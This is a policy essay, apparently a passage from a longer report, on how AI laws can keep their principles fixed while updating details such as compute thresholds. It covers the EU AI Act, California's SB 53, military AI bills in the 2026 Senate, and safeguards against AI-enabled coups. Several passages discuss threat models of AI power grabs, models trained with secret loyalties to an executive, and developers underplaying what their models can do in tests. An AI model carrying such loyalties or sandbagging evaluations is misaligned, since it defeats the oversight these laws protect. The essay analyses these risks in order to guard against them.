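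Mandatory votes on whether to call a constitutional convention have occasionally led to reform. Hawaii's voters agreed to a convention in 1976, and two years later they approved all 34 of its proposals, including a limit of two consecutive terms for the governor. But Rhode Island, in 1984, was the last state to approve a convention this way, and every such question from 1985 to 2024 failed, most by wide margins. About 83 per cent of New Yorkers voted no in 2017, as did about 70 per cent of Alaskans in 2022. In Hawaii in 1996 and Maryland in 2010, more people voted yes than no, but the rules effectively counted anyone who skipped the question as a no.

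Oklahoma's constitution requires that voters be asked at least once every twenty years whether to hold a constitutional convention, but the legislature has not put the question to them since 1970.

Voters may reject conventions because they are content with their constitutions, which they can already amend one provision at a time. The campaigns suggest that they also vote no because a convention can propose changes to anything, including provisions they value. In New York, public-sector unions campaigned hard against a convention because it could have reopened the clause that protects their pensions. In Alaska, opponents warned that a convention could remove the privacy clause that protects abortion. Such a vote tends to unite the defenders of every provision, which protects outdated rules as well as good ones.

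Every twenty years, a 37-member commission reviews Florida's constitution and puts its proposals directly on the ballot. Voters rejected all eight proposals in 1978, accepted eight of nine in 1998 and accepted all seven in 2018. Giving reviewers the power to put specific changes to a vote has produced more change than asking voters whether to hold a convention. However, the governor appoints 15 of the 37 members, and the commission can combine unrelated subjects in one proposal, as it did in 2018 with a ban on offshore oil drilling and a ban on vaping in indoor workplaces.

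### Reviews that put a good rule at risk

When a law has a set review date, its opponents know when to have their amendments ready. The review guarantees them official attention and perhaps a vote, at a time when the public may have forgotten why the law exists. Companies that pay lobbyists all year will be better prepared for it than citizens.

This risk is easy to exaggerate for an ordinary statute, because a majority can weaken the law at any time. The Commission did not need Article 112 to propose the Digital Omnibus, which became law about eight months later. The risk is greater for an entrenched law, because a review that ends in a vote with a lower threshold lets opponents get around the supermajority. Reviewers of an entrenched safeguard should therefore be free to criticise its principles, but changing those principles should still require the full supermajority. Similarly, under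 the AI Act, the Commission reviews the bans every year, but only Parliament and the Council can change them, by passing a new law.

Drafters can also set a minimum level of protection for the parts of a law that reviewers can change easily. According to the European Commission's report, the Commission can remove a use from the AI Act's high-risk list only if the use no longer poses a high risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. Schrepel writes, incorrectly according to that report, that the Commission can add uses but cannot remove them. The test lets the Commission remove obsolete entries and gives a court something to check if it removes an important one.

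A minimum level of protection against power grabs is harder to define, because a change such as deeper access for government inspectors can make it harder for a company's chief executive to seize power but easier for a president. Reviewers would have to assess each change against both threats, and a body appointed by the president alone is unlikely to take the threat from a president seriously. Dividing the appointments among both parties in Congress and the courts would help, as would publishing the evidence before anyone drafts amendments. A single-subject rule would stop legislators from attaching the repeal of a logging requirement to a popular update of the compute threshold.

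## Principles and technical details in AI laws

Reviewers can report that a rule is out of date, but somebody also needs the power to change it. Existing AI laws divide that power in different ways, so they test whether drafters can separate principles that should last from details that will need updating. The detail most visibly out of date is the compute threshold, the number of training operations above which a rule applies to a model.

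### What a compute threshold counts

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which adjust the model's numbers to fit its training data. A compute threshold is a set number of these operations. The Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers used in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. Ten thousand such chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take 100,000 chips.

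A developer can calculate how much computing power a training run will use before the run starts. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the preamble to the EU's AI Act relies on this, because developers have to allocate their computing power well in advance. Outsiders can also roughly check the figure against the number of chips and the amount of electricity the developer used. Tests of a model's abilities can't be run until the model exists, and a developer that wants a low score may not try very hard to find everything the model can do.

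*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for risk", because some models trained with a lot of compute are harmless and some trained with little may be dangerous.

Lawmakers also have to decide which operations count toward a compute threshold. The AI Act's preamble includes the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. California's definition, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces, covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, but does not mention artificial data.

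This matters more than it used to. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pre-training, the initial training on text, once used 90 to 99 per cent of total training compute. Developers now rely much more on other methods, including distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and can inherit much of its ability for a fraction of the compute. New York legislators saw this problem early, and the bill they passed in June 2025 would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

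### Why lawmakers chose 10^25 and 10^26

Both numbers were meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, when the Commission believed that this threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission can change the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models".

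Biden's order had set its threshold at 10^26 two months earlier. That was more than any known model had needed, so the reporting duty was aimed at the next generation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first model to cross the threshold was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

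A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which also used the 10^26 threshold. He warned in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, advised legislators to plan for replacing the metric as well as updating the threshold.

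### How the numbers aged

In 2025 the usual worry was that the thresholds would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The law firm Orrick, in its guide for companies, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), interprets SB 53's updating clause as a response to this "scope creep".

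Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that adjusts without anyone having to update the rule. If a rule covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it catches a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But developers can't apply it without knowing how much compute their rivals have used, and rivals tend to keep that secret. One enormous training run could also raise the threshold so far that the rule no longer covered any other developer, leaving the others unmonitored just as one company pulled ahead.

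Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 such improvements in two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and describes the resulting fall in compute needs as massive. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2025 would need about 10^25 in 2027, and a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss it.

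Something like this seems to have happened already. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), links to a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning, which California's definition also counts. A commenter there guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10^26 operations.

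If that guess is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because training one frontier model is enough. But many of the law's duties apply to individual models. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations does not count as one, however capable it is. The disclosure also weakens both 2025 forecasts, which were extrapolated from outside estimates of compute. If those estimates were also too high for other developers, fewer models will cross 10^26 operations than forecast.

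In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) had already recommended a lower compute threshold for federal law. It proposed covering developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations to train and that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The framework added that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make more sense. Anthropic would easily meet the financial test, so the lower threshold would add little to its own burden. Its advice still has some value, because few outsiders knew in June how many capable models a threshold of 10^26 would miss.

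Alternatives to compute also have problems. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers base voluntary limits partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan supports sharing loss figures and published Anthropic's. But pre-training loss doesn't reflect what a model learns through reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems. A statute that switched from compute to loss in 2027 could need a new measure by 2029.

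### The layers of the EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closer than any other AI law to sorting its own provisions by how easily they should change.

| Provision | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5), and the eight broad areas from which high-risk uses can come | Parliament and the Council, by passing a new law that the Commission has proposed |
| Specific high-risk uses within the eight areas (Article 7) | The Commission, by delegated act |
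| The 10^25 threshold, and the criteria for singling out a model below it (Articles 51 and 52) | The Commission, by delegated act |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Outside experts and companies, whom the Commission's AI Office convenes |
| Guidelines on how to read the act | The Commission alone |

A delegated act is a binding measure that the European Commission adopts under a power the legislature has given it. The EU's treaties allow delegated acts only for the "non-essential" parts of a law, so judges have had to decide which parts are essential. In 2012 the Court of Justice struck down rules that let border guards stop and search ships at sea. The Council had adopted the rules under a power to fill in details, and the Court held that a measure is essential if it requires political choices that belong to the legislature. This is a workable test for telling a principle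 from a detail, if judges are willing to apply it.

Article 7 of the AI Act also limits the Commission, which can add a use to the high-risk list only if the use falls within one of the list's eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. One area is the administration of justice and democratic processes, so the Commission could probably add software that decides which voters to strike from the register. It could not add armed robots, because the act excludes military AI.

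Under Article 97 of the EU AI Act, Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's delegated powers at any time. Each delegated act must wait three months, or six if either institution asks for more time, and it fails if either objects during that period. In Parliament an objection needs a majority of all members, currently 361 of 720, so absences help the Commission. The powers run for five years from August 2024 and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it, whereas under a true sunset clause they would lapse if nobody acted.

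The Commission also has a duty to use one of these powers. Under *Article 51*, as reproduced by the European Commission, it "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithmic improvements. The Commission judges what is necessary, so the duty may have little effect in practice, though its Joint Research Centre has developed a framework for adjusting the threshold.

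An outdated compute threshold matters less under the EU AI Act than under California's SB 53. The European rule applies to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. Using more than 10^25 operations in training only creates a presumption that a model has them, which the developer can contest by showing that the model's abilities do not pose a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists (Article 52, as published by Hannes Snellman), so it could still regulate a frontier model trained with only 10^24 operations. SB 53 defines frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 operations, so California's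 attorney general would have to wait for the legislature to change the law.

The code of practice sits below the threshold and tells developers in detail how they can comply. Nearly a thousand people and organisations helped draft it, and it came out in July 2025. More than twenty companies have signed, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

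### What the Digital Omnibus reopened

These layers restrain the Commission but not the legislature. Once the Commission has made a proposal, Parliament and the Council can amend any article of the AI Act by the same procedure they used to pass it. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, changed even the most protected layer by adding the ban on sexual images of real people without their consent. It also delayed the duties for the listed high-risk uses and postponed those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

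The postponement kept the high-risk list and the duties in the law but delayed when companies had to follow them. The Commission had a reasonable excuse, since the technical standards companies were supposed to rely on were late. A start date looks like a technical detail, but moving it suspends everything that depends on it. A government that wanted to get rid of a safeguard could postpone it every two years and never have to defend a repeal.

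The EU's AI Act is not entrenched in the way South Africa's founding values are. Its top layer is protected because a new law needs a proposal from the Commission, a majority in Parliament, and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A single national leader would struggle to control all three. An ordinary statute in a country with one dominant party has no such protection, however carefully its drafters arrange the layers.

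### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislators considered giving officials more power to update the law but decided against it. Under *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed, a state agency would have issued annual regulations updating the definition of a covered model, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a July 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis. By September, the Department of Technology could only offer the legislature guidance, according to a later Assembly analysis.

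That department must now recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether and how to change the definitions. It must consider outside opinion, federal and international thresholds, and whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply. It must also prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. These criteria favour compute, which is easy to calculate in advance, over tests of what a model can do, which are closer to what the law is about.

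If the department responded to Kaplan's disclosure by recommending a threshold of 10^25 on the last day allowed, the new threshold would normally apply from 2028 at the earliest, because California statutes usually take effect in the January after they pass. Legislators could make it apply sooner by passing it as an urgency measure, which takes two thirds of each house. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that this may require another law.

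New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report every year, so a permanent body will have reason to notice when a definition has stopped working. Illinois will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, so outsiders will regularly see which models the law misses. State laws also differ in small details. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, developers have 72 hours to report an incident under the RAISE Act, while the deadline under California's SB 53 depends on the incident's severity.

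All three states leave most of the technical detail to the developers. Each company writes its own safety framework, publishes it and has to follow it. In California it must review the framework at least once a year and explain any material change. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by John Bailey, approves of starting with transparency, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That argument is fair for biological weapons or cyberattacks, since the company usually wants to prevent them too. But letting companies write their own frameworks is a poor way to guard against a chief executive who plans to give the company's models a secret loyalty, because the same person can approve changes to the framework.

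California may soon give its officials much more power over AI. On 18 November, a state report called for mandatory standards, independent testing, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with legislators on the recommendations, starting in January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

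### When the principle goes out of date

Updating a number in a law only works if the rule that uses it still makes sense. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by intended use. It classed software for screening job applicants as high-risk, but not spam filters. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well because one model can screen applicants, filter spam and write code. The final act therefore added a separate set of rules for these models, including the 10^25 threshold.

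Schrepel, who scored the EU's digital laws for adaptability, concludes that a principle failed here. He argues that no reinterpretation could have made the categories fit, so legislators had to replace the foundations. He thinks they could do so only because the act was still a draft when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that a year or two later the old structure would have been fixed.

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, argues instead that the legislative process adapted, and that ChatGPT merely made the problem impossible to ignore. In this account, the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, and other groups warned about the gap in August 2021. The Council's Slovenian presidency raised it that November, and France pursued it through 2022. By the end of that year the Council had agreed that developers of general-purpose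 systems should have some duties. Parliament proposed tiered rules in June 2023, and the two institutions reached a deal in December.

Uuk has a stake in this version, since his employer lobbied for the change, but the dates support him. They also support Schrepel's point about the rigidity of adopted acts, which matters most for drafters, because all of this happened before adoption. The Digital Omnibus suggests that Schrepel exaggerates that rigidity. But the Omnibus took eight months and mostly postponed and trimmed existing duties, while agreeing on a new regime for general-purpose models took about two years.

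Whether the redesign would have survived an entrenched first draft depends on the amendment rule. A two-thirds rule would have been no obstacle by March 2024, when Parliament approved the finished act by 523 votes to 46, comfortably more than two thirds of its members. But in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy were still pushing for codes of conduct in place of binding rules for these models, and a rule like Canada's, which requires every government to agree, might have given any of the three a veto.

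This disagreement is partly about what to call a principle. Sorting AI by intended use relied on a theory of how companies would build and sell it, and that theory failed. The aim of protecting people's safety and rights, with stricter rules for greater dangers, survived. Drafters who want a principle to last should therefore describe the harm and leave out assumptions about the technology. A ban on using AI to escape lawful control would still work if developers changed how they build models, but a ban on secretly training a model above 10^26 operations would not. The second ban would also miss someone who runs a million copies of a modest model.

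### Disguised repeal

Whoever can update a rule can also make it ineffective. Disguised repeal means leaving a protected rule's text in place while changing the definitions, enforcement or funding that make it work. If an agency could set SB 53's compute threshold and raised it to 10^28 operations, the duty to report would remain in the statute but nobody would have to report anything, because a developer with 100,000 H100 chips would need almost eight years to reach the threshold.

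An exemption clause can undo most of a law that a supermajority passed, as happened with the US Corporate Transparency Act. The act required an estimated 32 million companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them. Congress passed it on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill that Trump had vetoed for other reasons, so it became law with the votes of more than two thirds of both houses. But the act let the Treasury exempt further kinds of company if their reports would not serve the public interest. In March 2025 Trump's Treasury used this clause, without a vote in Congress, to exempt every company formed in the United States. The act now covers only foreign companies registered to do business there.

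An agency can weaken a legal limit without changing the number by redefining what the limit applies to, as happened with showerheads. In 1992 Congress capped showerheads at 2.5 gallons a minute. In 2020 the Department of Energy decided that each nozzle counted as a separate showerhead, so a fixture with eight nozzles could lawfully use 20 gallons a minute. The Biden administration reversed this in 2021, and in 2025 Trump ordered the department to change it back. An agency could do the same to a compute threshold by treating each stage of training as a separate model. One run of 3 × 10^26 operations would then count as four models that each fall below the threshold.

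Enforcement can stop without any change in the rules. In February 2025 the acting head of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told its staff to stop nearly all work, though the law that created the bureau was still in force. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the state depends on one elected official's willingness to sue.

A broad power to adjust makes all this easier. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative, would have applied at 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". That wording would have let the commission keep the law up to date, but also raise the threshold until the law covered no one.

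### Letting an agency tighten but not loosen

One way to limit disguised repeal is to let an agency tighten a rule but not loosen it. The agency could lower a compute threshold or add a kind of model, but only the legislature could raise the threshold or remove a kind of model. I will call this one-way delegation.

Since 1987, American energy law has let the Department of Energy tighten efficiency standards for household appliances but not weaken them. In January 2001, the Clinton administration required new central air conditioners to be 30 per cent more efficient. The Bush administration tried to cut this to 20 per cent, but a federal appeals court blocked it in 2004. The department could still redefine the products a standard covered, as it did with showerheads, so a one-way rule for AI would have to cover definitions, exemptions, start dates and counting methods as well as the numerical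 standard.

With such a power, California could have responded to Kaplan's disclosure in months. But the power would make mistakes hard to correct. An agency that lowered the threshold to 10^25 in 2027 could not raise it again if Kumar and Manning turned out to be right and hundreds of ordinary models crossed it by 2029. Anthropic's extra test of revenue or research spending would exempt smaller companies. An agency that knows it can't reverse a change may also wait too long to tighten anything.

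One-way delegation also has to account for rules that restrain companies but strengthen a president. For example, an official could use California's proposed shutdown power to switch off a rival's AI while leaving an ally's running. The agency should therefore be free to expand what developers must disclose and who the duty covers, but only the legislature should be able to give the government new powers. Anthropic's framework also suggests that any such regime should require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards and let developers challenge it in court.

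When a threshold does need loosening, drafters could let the agency propose a higher one that takes effect only if the legislature approves it, with a vote guaranteed within a set time. This would keep the decision public, but it would be slow, and developers of harmless models would keep filing reports while they waited.

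## The argument for entrenching principles and leaving details open

Adaptive entrenchment means protecting a rule's principle strongly while leaving its technical details easy to change. The case for it joins two arguments that earlier sections treated apart. Landau and Dixon want constitutions to guard a small democratic core much more closely than the rest of the text, and Schrepel wants technology laws that officials can revise as evidence comes in. Applied to a law against AI power grabs, the combined argument has six premises:

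1. A safeguard against a power grab matters most when the people in power want it gone.
2. People in power can repeal an ordinary law.
3. Making repeal harder therefore helps.
4. Making repeal harder also makes correction harder.
5. Principles go out of date more slowly than technical details.
6. Drafters can separate the two.

If all six premises hold, legislators should entrench the principle and leave the details open. Few people dispute premise 2, and Kentucky's trouble with its judges' salaries makes premise 4 plausible, but the other four have serious critics.

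### Whose power the rule restrains

Premise 1 fits a president better than a company's chief executive. The 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters. A president may be able to get a law repealed through allies in the legislature, while a chief executive can only lobby for repeal. Most governments also have selfish reasons to keep rules that stop a company from becoming more powerful than they are.

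Andy Hall, a political economist at the Hoover Institution, draws a similar line in an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall*. He separates the fears that a company, a government or an AI system becomes a dictator, and warns that people who confuse them can hardly think clearly about remedies. Rules that bind the armed forces and police need protection from the people who command them, while those for developers can mostly stay in ordinary statutes, which a legislature can fix quickly. Leaving them there becomes risky once a developer and a president are working together.

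### Whether a usurper would ignore the text

Someone willing to seize power by force is presumably willing to break a constitution, which casts doubt on premise 3. James Madison called written limits on power "parchment barriers" in 1788 and doubted that they would hold on their own. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association defended this year's Senate bills on military AI. But he conceded in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress".

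Hall thinks a text is not a constitution if one party writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. He was describing the document Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models, but the same problem can arise in governments. A clause that only the president's appointees can enforce is weak, no matter how many votes it takes to repeal.

The best reply is that usurpers need other people's support. In a 1997 article, the political scientist Barry Weingast modelled a ruler who can abuse one group of citizens as long as another group stays loyal. The two groups could stop the ruler together, but each must be confident that the other will act, and they disagree about what counts as abuse. A written limit can settle that disagreement in advance.

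An officer weighing whether to refuse an order that looks illegal needs confidence that others will refuse too. Suppose refusing is worth 1 to the officer if enough others refuse and the plot collapses, and −4 if the others obey and the plotters punish the refusal. If p is the chance that enough others refuse, the expected value of refusing is positive when p > 4(1 − p), or when p is above 80 per cent. The values are invented, but a harsher punishment always raises the confidence that each officer needs. A plain rule that every officer has learned can supply some of that confidence, because each knows that the others know the rule too.

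This reply works only while the plot needs officers. An army of robots that obey the president contains nobody who could refuse, so a clear rule has no one to coordinate. Once loyal machines do most of the military's work, the wording of a clause will hardly matter, so the rule has to take effect before then, by governing what the armed forces may buy and what developers train the systems to refuse.

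Entrenching a rule also makes repeal slow and public, so an attempt to repeal it warns people. Protesters in Ecuador used the delay to win a postponement that kept Rafael Correa out of the 2017 election. A plotter can instead break the rule in secret, but then loses the claim to be acting lawfully, which some judges and officers will care about.

### Whether it binds later voters

One objection to entrenchment, which lawyers call the dead hand of the past, is that it binds people who never agreed to it. Thomas Jefferson made this objection in a letter to Madison in September 1789. Using life expectancy tables, he calculated that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and every law should expire by then. He thought a new generation's power to repeal old laws was no substitute for expiry, because no form of government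 lets the majority get its way without obstruction.

Madison replied the next February that a government revised so often would lose public respect and breed factions, and that the living owe something for improvements the dead have made. In 1988, the political theorist Stephen Holmes gave an answer that is more useful for AI safeguards. He argued that some limits on a majority preserve its ability to decide anything at all. A rule against private armies, for example, takes one option away from today's voters but protects later elections.

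The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to this argument in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), because citizens also disagree about what democracy requires. Some voters may sincerely want a strong president with direct control of automated police. Waldron's objection is strong against a long list of entrenched safeguards but much weaker against one narrow rule. Even with one narrow rule, though, a two-thirds requirement would let just over a third of legislators overrule those voters. A lower threshold, with two votes separated by an election, would reduce this problem because a large and lasting majority could still change the rule.

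### Whether anyone knows enough to choose principles

Dickinson and Frazier would reject premise 5. They think legislators know too little about AI to write lasting rules, even broadly worded ones. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed", a phrase meant to be neutral about technology, yet courts have struggled to apply it to works people make with AI.

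The copyright example shows that a broad phrase can hide an assumption, in this case about how people create things. A rule that armies serve lawful authority assumes much less about machines, because lawmakers wrote such rules for soldiers long before robots existed. Senator Slotkin's office similarly argues in its summary of the AI Guardrails Act that militaries must decide which decisions stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". A principle like this does not need rewriting each time AI improves.

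Waiting also risks losing the chance to agree on safeguards. The Forethought report argues that agreement is possible today because even powerful leaders would want protection if they did not know who would end up controlling the strongest AI systems. A leader who has already won control no longer has that reason to accept limits.

Dickinson and Frazier accept narrow, temporary statutes where AI creates truly new risks to society as a whole. A ban on private armies would work poorly as a temporary statute, since a plotter could wait for it to expire. Their doubts apply more strongly to technical duties, for which they recommend "sunrise" clauses. These delay a duty until certain conditions are met, such as an agency being able to enforce it. Audits for secret loyalties seem a good candidate, because an agency without skilled staff would only collect paperwork. But a hostile government could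 delay the audits indefinitely by leaving the agency without skilled staff, so the clause would also need a latest start date.

### Whether the protection lies in the details

The most damaging objection is to premise 6. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who writes about automated warfare, told Responsible Statecraft that Slotkin's bill requires "appropriate" human judgment without defining the word, a loophole he thinks is "likely to render the proposed legislation meaningless". On this view, a principle protects nobody until someone fills in the details, and that person holds the real power.

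The American campaign against Iran shows how much can depend on a detail such as the time allowed for checking each target. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). That is one every 86 seconds. Ten officers sharing the checks round the clock would each have had about 14 minutes per target, and a hundred would have had well over two hours. A rule that requires human judgment permits both arrangements unless somebody sets a minimum time per target.

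González is right that drafters cannot completely separate principles from details, but they can do better than leaving a vague word undefined. One way to sort provisions is to ask whether progress in AI alone could make them wrong. It could easily make a minimum of 14 minutes per target wrong, by speeding up enemy attacks or making the checking easier, but it could not make it right for a police force to follow one person's private orders. For provisions that need updating, one-way delegation lets an agency strengthen a detail but not weaken it. A court can also strike down a detail that defeats a clear principle, provided the judges are independent.

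### Military AI bills in the 2026 Congress

Congress has begun to write rules of this kind, though only as ordinary statutes. Just Security compares six Senate bills on military AI from 2026. Slotkin's bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), would ban three things with no end date: using AI to launch nuclear weapons, using AI to track or profile people in the United States without an individual legal basis, and using autonomous weapons to kill without appropriate human judgment. Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would also stop the Department of Defense from using AI to assign threat scores to Americans in the United States or to map their movements and contacts, with exceptions for purposes such as protecting bases from a specific threat.

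Neither bill specifies whom a weapon must obey. Both require human judgment, but a president who personally commanded an army of robots would meet that requirement. The waiver in Slotkin's bill lets the Secretary of Defense exempt an autonomous weapon if, among other things, it produces results "inconsistent with commander intent" no more often than trained people do. A robot that carried out a plotter's orders perfectly would pass this test, and a soldier's refusal to follow the same orders would count as an error.

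Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closer to a rule against private command. The chain of command for AI weapons would have to match the one for operations without them, and a commissioned officer would have to hold "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over each use of force, which keeps someone in place who can refuse. The bill's surveillance bans would also apply to any other agency that received the Pentagon's analysis.

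But exceptions near the end of Schiff's bill lift several sections, including the surveillance bans, for unarmed platforms and for autonomous systems that are not weapons. Read literally, they could exempt a surveillance drone, and perhaps the software that tracks people. Schiff presumably did not intend that, but it is a good example of what González fears, since a few lines about scope could undo the bill's most important bans.

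The proposals differ most in how the Pentagon can get around them.

| Proposal | Exception | What Congress has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | The Secretary of Defense can waive the autonomous-weapons ban for up to a year at a time, and renew the waiver | Nothing; it receives a notice within five days |
| Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed | The Secretary can exempt some supervised weapons from legal and review requirements by finding them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives | Object, or the exemption stands |
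| Gillibrand | The Secretary can ask to field an autonomous weapon that the bill otherwise bans | Pass a resolution naming the weapon; the approval lapses after three years |
| Senate committee's defence policy bill | No waiver of the ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment | Change the law |

Gillibrand's version makes the ban permanent and lets the permission expire, which is the pattern that the evidence on sunset clauses supports. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict also prefers a vote in Congress to a waiver. But the vote is easier to win than it looks, because Gillibrand's bill limits Senate debate on the resolution to ten hours, so a simple majority could pass it without the sixty votes that most Senate bills need. The resolution can also leave committee after 20 days, so a president with narrow control of both houses could get approval within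 weeks.

The bills also cite outside documents as of a fixed date. Slotkin's bill ties other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to a Pentagon directive "dated January 25, 2023", and Schiff's ties weapons design to the department's ethical principles as they stood on 1 January 2025. A fixed date stops a later Secretary from weakening the rule by rewriting the document. But it also freezes technical text, and the House's defence bill would order the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive. A drafter could keep the fixed date for the principles and let the technical parts follow later versions that are at least as strict.

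Neither Slotkin's bill nor Gillibrand's sets a date for reassessing the law itself. Gillibrand's requires a yearly briefing to the armed services committees, and Schiff's requires a report every six months on any weapon in use that does not comply.

The Senate referred the Slotkin, Gillibrand and Schiff bills to its Armed Services Committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists the same referral for a bill that appears to be Coons and Reed's. The committee added its own rules to the annual defence policy bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, these largely follow the Coons-Reed text and are less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democrats' proposals. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that they would still ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.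 The House's version of the bill is less prescriptive.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two bills in mid-October, using the version passed by the full House and the Senate committee's version. Congress usually passes a compromise in December or January. If the rules survive, the yearly defence bill will give legislators a regular chance to update them, but opponents could also use it to delete them, since it is very long and Congress feels obliged to pass it.

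The Pentagon may not need to delete any of the committee's text to weaken it. The text relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that AI weapons work as intended, and the Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

### An illustrative design

The following illustrative design uses invented numbers and an imaginary country with a president, a two-house legislature, independent courts and a constitution that legislators can amend. The design's principle is that AI used by the armed forces and police must serve lawful authority and never one person's private command.

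Most of the rules proposed here come from the Forethought report. It recommends that developers set rules that stop models from helping with coups, have outsiders test whether models follow those rules, have models audited for secret loyalties, and maintain security strong enough to stop the company's own executives. Developers should also share information about their models' abilities and give several independent groups access to the models. According to the report, governments should require all this, build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and buy military AI from more than one supplier. They should also forbid official AI to serve partisan interests and prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup.

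The report also suggests putting rules against coups into developers' contracts with governments, and counts "technically enforced terms of service" among the safeguards that one leader cannot remove alone. A dispute in early 2026 suggests this is optimistic. Anthropic wanted safeguards in its Pentagon contract against spying on Americans and fully autonomous targeting. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", labelled the company a supply chain risk and signed with OpenAI instead. Because the Pentagon could change supplier even though it could not remove Anthropic's terms, the main duties in the design bind the government as buyer, whichever company it chooses.

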